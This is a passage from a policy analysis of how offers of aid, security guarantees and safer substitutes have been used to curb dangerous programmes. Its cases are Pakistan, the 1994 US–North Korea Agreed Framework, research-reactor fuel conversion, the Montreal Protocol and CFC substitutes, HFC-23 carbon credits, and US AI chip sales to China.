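The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave Pakistan the stronger bargaining position. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Cleary describes as an annual sum and other accounts describe as a two-year total. Pakistan rejected the offer as too little. The Reagan administration soon agreed to $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress made an exception to the law that barred aid to countries with unsafeguarded enrichment plants.

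The contrast suggests that an offer of protection works better than an offer of arms, but the cases differ in other ways. Pakistan had just lost a war to India, which then tested a nuclear device, so Pakistan's W was probably higher than South Korea's. American aims also conflicted in Pakistan, whereas they coincided in Korea, where a bomb would have upset relations with China and the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether the guarantee Pakistan asked for in 1974 would have satisfied Bhutto, and it would have committed the United States to fight India, a large obligation to accept for a chance of restraint.

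South Korea is still bargaining over protection. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in 2023 that his country could build nuclear weapons. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* finds that the declaration calmed the debate but did not end it. Dalton (2026) notes that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw now see merit in allies having their own nuclear weapons. A U.S. government that held this view would have little reason to offer protection in return for restraint.

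### The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States could not threaten to abandon North Korea, an enemy it had never protected. It offered reactors, oil and better relations instead.

By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and was building two larger reactors. In 1993, after the IAEA challenged its account of how much plutonium it had made, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the small reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. Former President Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained a promise to freeze the programme, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October.

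The agreement called for both sides to move in stages, so that neither had to deliver everything first.

| Stage | North Korea's part | American part |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and work on the larger reactors, with IAEA monitoring | Arrange up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and begin easing trade restrictions |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Comply fully with safeguards, which included accounting for past plutonium | Complete a significant part of the reactor project |
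| By completion | Dismantle the frozen plants and give up the spent fuel | Provide two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, with 2003 as the target |

The oil replaced the energy that North Korea would lose by freezing its own reactors. The light-water reactors were the safe alternative. They would also produce plutonium, but North Korea would have to import their enriched fuel. An operator must also shut down a light-water reactor to remove spent fuel, so inspectors can more easily notice early removal.

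The freeze began promptly, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay for most of the work through an international consortium, which needed agreement among governments that distrusted North Korea and sometimes each other. A North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea in 1996, and North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. The US Congress disliked the agreement, and oil shipments often arrived late. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, only a year before the target date for completion.

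That October the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret uranium enrichment programme. The Americans reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped delivering the oil in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving the treaty. It restarted the small reactor, extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

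### Whether the freeze was worth the price

Defenders of the agreement point out that North Korea produced no known plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. In *Hinge Points* (2023), Siegfried Hecker argues that the Bush administration made a grave mistake by abandoning the agreement, because the enrichment programme was a more distant danger than the plutonium that the freeze was holding back. Some American officials had wanted to end the agreement anyway. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for".

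Critics reply that North Korea made a promise it did not intend to keep. It received oil during a famine that might have threatened the regime, kept the rods and its scientists, and bought enrichment technology from Khan's network. Its defenders can say that the United States was slow to deliver the reactors and lift sanctions. But the enrichment work probably started in the late 1990s, well before the 2003 target date for the reactors, so North Korea was at least hedging.

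How advanced the programme was in 2002 is less certain. The CIA told Congress that November that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American intelligence agencies later became less confident about the programme's progress. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which confirmed that the ambition was real but not how far the programme had advanced by 2002.

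The CIA estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the freeze prevented it from making about 48 kg over eight years, or six of the IAEA's significant quantities. The larger reactors would have made about 275 kg a year between them once North Korea finished them, which the CIA thought would take several years. If they had then run for four years at half that rate, they would have made another 550 kg, enough for almost 70 bombs.

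The larger figure is doubtful, because North Korea's economy was collapsing and it might never have completed those reactors. But the reactors deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea has not completed them since, so halting their construction may be the agreement's most lasting effect. The agreement only delayed North Korea's access to the plutonium in the 8,000 rods.

The United States spent about $400 million on the agreement, mostly for oil, and its partners spent about $1.5 billion on reactors that never produced power. Even on the smaller estimate, this seems a reasonable price for delaying a hostile government's arsenal by several years. The agreement is much weaker evidence about whether light-water reactors can replace a weapons programme, because North Korea never received the reactors.

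### Whether payment invites extortion

Rewarding a government for stopping a weapons programme could encourage others to start one, much as some chemical companies made more of a pollutant to be paid for destroying it. The rewarded government could also ask for more later.

North Korea did come back for more aid. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that it was hiding a nuclear plant underground at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let Americans visit the next year, after the United States promised more food aid, and they found empty tunnels. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor again and then disable it, in return for up to a million tonnes of oil or equivalent aid, but that deal collapsed as well. In 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said he was "tired of buying the same horse twice".

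There is less evidence that other governments copied North Korea. Lanoszka's list of nuclear weapons activity outside the superpowers, which runs to 2012, contains only one country that started after 1994: Syria, which hid its reactor instead of asking for payment to stop. The agreement did not lead to many new programmes, though the list would not show whether a government used an existing programme to bargain.

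Lanoszka thinks few allies bluff about nuclear weapons because bluffing is dangerous. A bluff conspicuous enough to worry the protector may also alarm an enemy, while a subtler one may have no effect. An ally that fears abandonment because its protector is unpredictable would also have to rely on that protector to respond as planned.

In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe examines successful and unsuccessful attempts by Japan, West Germany, South Korea and North Korea to win concessions by threatening to build a bomb. He finds that more nuclear capability does not always bring more bargaining power. Threats are not believable from a country with too little capability, and a country with too much cannot convincingly promise to stop. Bargaining power is greatest around the point where a country becomes able to produce bomb material. This limits extortion, since most governments are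 far from that point and getting there is expensive. It also gives suppliers a reason to leave enrichment and reprocessing out of their offers, because either would move the recipient closer to it.

Volpe's argument conflicts somewhat with Bas and Coe's expectation that deals will come either early or very late. North Korea's 1994 deal fits their expectation slightly better, since the country had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Its promise to stop was also hard to believe, for the reason Volpe gives.

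Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) finds that rewards make governments more likely to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, especially when backed by a threat of force, and can help leaders retreat without humiliation. As with fuel offers, selection may explain some of this effect, because American officials are more likely to put together a generous package when they think the other side is ready to deal.

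Pauly's assurance dilemma also applies to such threats. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry called the Libyan deal a trick to disarm a country before attacking it.

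## Replacing the dangerous material: reactor fuel and ozone-depleting chemicals

A government that turns down reactor fuel, aircraft or a security guarantee may want the bomb itself. The operator of a research reactor usually wants only neutrons, and a refrigerator manufacturer wants a gas that cools. For such users, W, the value of the dangerous thing for its own sake, is close to zero, so they should accept a safer material if it does the same job and the extra cost is smaller than the penalty for refusing.

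Two campaigns to replace dangerous materials have run for decades. One replaces the highly enriched uranium (HEU) in research reactors with low-enriched uranium (LEU). The other has replaced most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Why uranium density matters

Scientists use research reactors to run experiments with neutrons, test materials and make medical isotopes. Many experiments need an intense neutron beam, which is easiest to get from a small core packed with uranium-235. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore supplied weapons-grade fuel for many of the reactors they exported. A thief who stole enough fresh fuel, or a host government that seized it, could extract bomb material without an enrichment plant.

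In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme at Argonne National Laboratory to run these reactors on LEU. The difficulty was fitting enough uranium into the core. A core that needs 10 kg of uranium-235 holds about 11 kg of uranium in total if the fuel is 93% enriched, but about 51 kg at 19.75%, just under the LEU limit. Nearly all the extra is uranium-238, which absorbs some of the neutrons. Rebuilding a reactor around a bigger core would be very expensive, so the new fuel had to hold almost five times as much uranium in the same space.

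The densest of the main HEU fuels in 1978 contained 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Currently-Qualified Fuels*. To convert, a reactor using it would need LEU fuel with about 8 grams. Many reactors used less dense fuel and were easier to convert. By 1990 Argonne had developed LEU fuels with up to 7 grams, according to its *Summary report on fuel development and miniplate fabrication for the RERTR Program*. In 1988 American regulators approved a uranium silicide fuel with 4.8 grams, which was dense enough for most of the smaller reactors.

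### Supply and take-back terms

The new fuel alone gave operators little reason to switch, because HEU worked well and changing fuel required a new safety assessment. But the United States was the main Western supplier of HEU and could also take back spent fuel, which operators found expensive to store.

In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for research reactors. An operator could still buy HEU if no suitable low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel existed, provided that the operator promised to switch when one became available and the United States was developing one. At the time, the United States was not doing its part. It had stopped accepting spent HEU fuel from abroad at the end of 1988, and work on new fuels had stalled. Both resumed in the mid-1990s. Operators that agreed to convert could then send their spent fuel to the United States, free of charge if they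 were in poorer countries. A later arrangement with Russia and the IAEA returned Soviet-supplied fuel.

The restriction was weaker when a customer had another supplier. The Technical University of Munich designed a new reactor, FRM II, to use HEU despite American objections, and bought the uranium from Russia. German regulators licensed the reactor in 2003 on the condition that it convert by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. It started up in 2004, but no suitable fuel was available by the deadline.

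The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs the programme. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) reports that the programme had reached its 111th conversion or verified shutdown, at a Japanese university, by December 2025. The total probably includes a few medical isotope plants, since NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* divides an earlier total of 109 into 104 reactors and five isotope facilities.

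The total also overstates what the new fuel achieved. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors* counts 71 reactors that switched to LEU and 31 that closed. Old reactors close for many reasons, so the new fuel may have had little to do with up to three in ten of these cases.

The IAEA has helped remove almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from research reactor sites, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. Removals continue, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) describes one from Venezuela's closed RV-1 reactor. In 2026 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimated that about 4 tonnes of HEU were in countries without nuclear weapons at the start of 2025, out of about 1,240 tonnes worldwide, most of it in weapons or available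 for them.

Converting a reactor removes the need for HEU, but the owner may still want to keep the material. South Africa switched its SAFARI-1 reactor to LEU fuel by 2009 but has kept roughly 200 kg of HEU from its old weapons programme, despite American requests to give it up. In Iran, conversion had an unforeseeable benefit. Because the Tehran research reactor no longer ran on weapons-grade fuel, Iran had no civilian excuse for enriching uranium beyond 20%.

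### Medical isotopes

Hospitals perform tens of millions of scans a year with technetium-99m, which forms as molybdenum-99 decays. To make molybdenum-99, producers put small uranium targets in a reactor for about a week and then dissolve them. Only a few per cent of the uranium-235 splits in that time, so the waste from an HEU target could still be used in a weapon. An LEU target yields the same isotope but needs about five times as much uranium and leaves more waste.

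Producers feared that switching would raise costs and interrupt supplies to patients. In 2005 they persuaded Congress to exempt HEU exports for isotope production in five countries from the 1992 conditions. In 2012 Congress set a date for ending the exports, but allowed officials to postpone it if isotopes were scarce. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, also began paying hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU.

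Canada's largest producer left the market instead of converting, and its reactor closed in 2018. The export ban took effect in January 2022. Belgium's producer was the last big international supplier to convert, finishing in 2023. It had a deadline, a customer willing to pay slightly more, and a substitute that doctors could not distinguish from the original.

### The reactors that still use HEU

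Eight high-performance reactors outside Russia were still running on 93% enriched uranium in 2026, according to FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*. Five are in the United States, and Germany, France and Belgium have one each. Some specialised reactors also remain, including Kazakhstan's IGR. The National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026) describes experimental low-enriched uranium fuel assemblies that engineers have made for the IGR.

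The density problem is much worse in these reactors. FRM II's present fuel holds up to 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so an LEU version would need about 14. Only nearly solid uranium metal is that dense, but pure uranium swells badly in a reactor. Engineers therefore add 10% molybdenum, which makes the metal more stable and still leaves about 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

They had hoped to use an easier fuel, with particles of a similar alloy scattered through aluminium. In 2004 some test plates swelled and burst, and improved versions also proved inadequate around 2013. Each round of testing takes four to six years and depends on the results of the one before.

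Reactor conversion is progressing slowly. In November 2026 the French company Framatome produced the first trial fuel plates for FRM II, using depleted uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). The FRM II facility expects to lose at most 10% of its neutron flux, averaged across its instruments. Belgium's BR2 reactor is further ahead, and its owner has asked regulators for permission to use LEU (IPFM's *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026)). Almost a decade ago, Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* reported that the last American conversion was due in 2032.

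Meanwhile, Russia has created a new civilian use for HEU. Zhang (2026) reports that Russia supplied the first core for China's CFR-600 breeder reactor and signed a contract to provide HEU fuel for seven years. China already has nuclear weapons, so the shipments do not bring a new country closer to a bomb, but they make it harder to persuade other reactor owners that civilian reactors should not use HEU.

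### From aerosol cans to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from 1928 as a safe alternative to refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were cheap and stable, and industry later used them in aerosol sprays and insulating foam and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, responded. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but lobbied against restrictions in the meantime.

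Aerosols were easy to change because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed. The consumer products company Johnson Wax stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, other companies followed, and the United States banned most CFC propellants in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a new chemical. DuPont began looking for one in the mid-1970s but stopped funding the search in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration showed little interest in further regulation and new studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer.

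British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported an international limit on CFC emissions. A year later, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998.

DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman rejected a request from three senators to stop production. Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*. An international panel had just found ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Governments meeting in London in 1990 agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries up to 1996. Within a decade of the protocol, world production and consumption had fallen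 by more than 80%.

### Whether the substitutes or the rule came first

Some scholars think the Montreal Protocol succeeded because industry already had substitutes. There is good evidence that DuPont, at least, knew of possible substitutes. In a September 1986 statement, the company said that its research, published in 1980, had identified several compounds suitable for some uses of CFCs. One of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production.

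DuPont also had a commercial reason to want a limit on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe found that CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, this commercial interest led DuPont to ally with environmental groups.

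The same evidence shows why a rule was needed. In 1986 DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had given it an incentive to commercialise the compounds, and estimated that it could introduce them in about five years if it had one. When it announced its CFC phase-out in March 1988, company officials still thought substitutes for key uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont had candidate chemicals but lacked toxicity tests, factories to make them, and refrigerators designed to use them.

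In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) measured how research changed after the protocol by comparing American patents that mentioned any of 14 leading CFC substitutes with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more each year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400%.

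That figure includes some patents several times, because many mention more than one substitute. The safer estimate is an increase of about 135%, which Dugoua found by counting each patent once and comparing the total with a weighted mix of similar chemicals.

Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they should have rushed to patent them in the following months, before a competitor did. In addition, 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

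The study cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the science. Scientists firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs within months of the signing, and chemical companies could have expected strict national laws even without an international agreement. Public pressure on brands is an unlikely explanation, because patents also rose for substitutes that consumers never encountered. But fear of national regulation would have affected those chemicals too.

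The most convincing explanation is that each step made the next one easier. Known candidate substitutes made a 50% cut look feasible, and the cut persuaded companies to invest. Their progress then made a full ban acceptable in 1990. Some users found better alternatives than the ones DuPont was preparing. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning.

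### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

A country outside the protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs and taken business from those that complied. The negotiators therefore restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of goods made with them. Staying out became more costly as more countries joined, since each new member was another lost market. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

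Developing countries objected that rich countries had caused the problem and consumed more than 80% of CFCs. But their own use was growing quickly, so the treaty would have failed without them. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, which both had done by 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion.

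In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. The fund would not pay to convert any capacity installed after July 1995, so that companies would not build CFC factories in order to be paid for closing them. Governments refused to make DuPont and its competitors license their technology, so poorer countries received money but had to negotiate for the technology.

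### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Many of the new chemicals were greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, does not harm the ozone layer, but a kilogram of it warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. A kilogram of CFC-12 causes nearly eight times as much warming as a kilogram of HFC-134a, so the switch helped the climate at first. The new chemicals became a problem because their use grew as hundreds of millions of people bought refrigerators and air conditioners.

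In 2016 governments amended the protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut the use of such gases by 80% to 85% over about three decades. They could reuse the existing timetables, trade limits and fund, so cutting the first substitute this way was easier than starting a new treaty.

### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 American government scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later, researchers using air measurements from South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

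China closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The air measurements revealed the illegal production and helped to stop it, but only after several years. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to show where the rest of the increase came from.

### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, one of the early CFC substitutes, also produce a little HFC-23 as a waste gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty let factories that destroyed the gas earn carbon credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide, and sell them to companies or governments with emissions targets.

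Suppose a factory produces 30 kg of HFC-23 as waste with each tonne of HCFC-22, a rate of 3%. Destroying that waste costs less than €351 and earns the factory 351 credits, which are worth €3,510 at €10 each. If the manager lets the waste rate rise to 4%, the factory earns another €1,170 per tonne of HCFC-22. The credits could be worth more than it cost to make the HCFC-22.

As this arithmetic suggests, Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that factories in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

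The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where three projects at two chemical plants earned 54 million credits for destroying HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the projects at first followed rules that limited how much waste gas could earn credits. In June 2011 the projects dropped those limits and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste gas production immediately jumped to levels the plants had never reported before. Most of the increase came from generating more waste gas per unit of the main product, not from making more of that product.

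Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that 28 to 33 million of the credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued without the limits. Outside auditors did not prevent the excess. One auditing firm had confirmed documents stating that the plants already destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, but another later confirmed revised documents stating that they had destroyed none.

A later study of the developing-country projects is more favourable. It found that some factories received too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Even if they did, buyers paid up to €24 a credit for work that cost less than €1. Requiring factories to destroy the gas, and giving them a grant for the equipment, would have been far cheaper and given them no reason to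 produce more of it. The Kigali amendment now requires them to destroy it as far as practicable.

### Deadlines and the size of the market

Replacement worked for most reactors and most uses of CFCs because the substitute did the same job at an affordable price, a binding rule required the change, and outsiders could check that it had happened. Checking was much easier than looking for a hidden enrichment plant, because inspectors know where the research reactors are and can measure the enrichment of their fuel, and CFCs can be detected in the air. The added cost was modest for most buyers, since the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

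The reactor rules required operators to convert only once a suitable fuel existed, so FRM II missed its 2010 deadline without penalty. The Montreal Protocol instead set deadlines while important substitutes were still years from sale, which gave chemical companies a reason to develop them quickly.

A fixed date might have sped up work on reactor fuel, but it might also have closed some of the world's best neutron sources. The alloy was technically hard to develop, and only a few reactors needed it. The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, so companies competed to develop replacements with their own money, while governments have had to pay for most of the research on reactor fuel.

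## Selling AI chips to discourage a rival chip industry

Chinese AI companies want computing power and have little reason to care who makes the chips, much as refrigerator manufacturers had no attachment to CFCs, but the Chinese government cares a good deal. The best AI chips come from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China to limit the country's compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. The restrictions have also shifted AI work to chips from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer.

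Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, opposed the restrictions for years. In April he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, defended selling weaker chips to China in 2025, arguing that Huawei would otherwise have the Chinese market to itself and could use it to grow and compete abroad. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On this view, American chips that are good but not the best are a safe alternative to a Chinese chip industry, because Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, American developers keep the better chips, and Huawei lacks the customers it needs to improve.

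Opponents of the sales are worried about advanced Chinese AI rather than a rival chip industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the export controls are about advanced AI, and that semiconductors matter because AI needs so much compute. Unlike reactor fuel, which can't enrich uranium, an Nvidia chip can train the same models as a Huawei chip, usually faster, so selling it directly helps China develop advanced AI. Opponents also argue that China's self-reliance policy is older than the controls and will continue whatever America sells. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the controls.

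China sees a domestic chip industry as a way to secure its supply. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), after the United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, many Chinese companies realised that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become an obstacle they couldn't get around. In terms of the make-or-buy model, Washington attributes China's interest in making chips to W, the desire for the capability itself, while Beijing would attribute much of it to qL, the expected loss from a cutoff. A trustworthy offer of chips would reduce qL but not W.

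### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and the department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed within the new limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

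This time the Chinese government resisted. Regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending that October.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences case by case and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals.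 Yet Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

By then, China was the main obstacle to sales. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own case-by-case licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

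On 16 November the United States moved against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200-generation products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

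### How far China is behind

The research group Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at roughly 25 times that of Huawei's.

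The gap between the two countries is smaller than that, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China also has other chipmakers, older Nvidia chips and chips that companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Comparing individual data centres avoids some of this difficulty. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, worked out how much power the computers could use, and matched this to the chips Huawei was selling at the time.

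The Horinger data centre has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute. Buildings and electricity explain less of the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States has 56, although both totals include non-AI data centres.

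Chip sales could quickly increase China's supply of compute. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, with more memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. If the chips Nvidia sold for $2.4 billion cost $30,000 each, there were about 80,000 of them, enough for roughly another Horinger. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

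### Whether Nvidia would take Huawei's customers

The case for selling AI chips depends on Huawei losing business, but Huawei currently can't make enough chips to meet demand. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 300 units of compute a year and Huawei can make 100. If Nvidia sells them 150, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China's supply rises from 100 to 250. Huawei loses sales only once Nvidia sells more than 200, and by then China has three times as much compute. Selling enough chips to reduce Huawei's sales would therefore give up much of the American lead that opponents of chip exports want to protect. Smaller Nvidia sales might still force Huawei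 to cut its prices, leaving it less money for research.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's output whether or not Nvidia sells finished chips in China. The United States could sell the chips and still withhold the equipment, as a nuclear supplier can sell fuel without selling centrifuges.

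The argument for selling may strengthen later. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, so that by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will increasingly limit its total compute. If Huawei could then make more chips than customers wanted, competition from Nvidia would hurt it more. But China would by then have a larger industry to protect, and Beijing could keep Nvidia out.

Huawei's output is a poor test of past US export policy. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, when H20 sales stopped and restarted, and should make nearly twice as many in 2026, when Washington allowed H200 sales. This increase is weak evidence that opening the market failed to slow Huawei, because Beijing kept most of the H200s out and Huawei's production depended heavily on how much foreign memory it had stored. Annual estimates also can't isolate the effect of a three-month ban.

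### What Chinese companies choose

Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which America does not allow China to buy. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Companies that accept the cost and legal risk of getting these chips must value them highly.

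Huawei is more competitive at inference, or running a finished model for users. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, it typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each stream. These speeds somewhat overstate the system's performance, because it had already stored results for most of the input.

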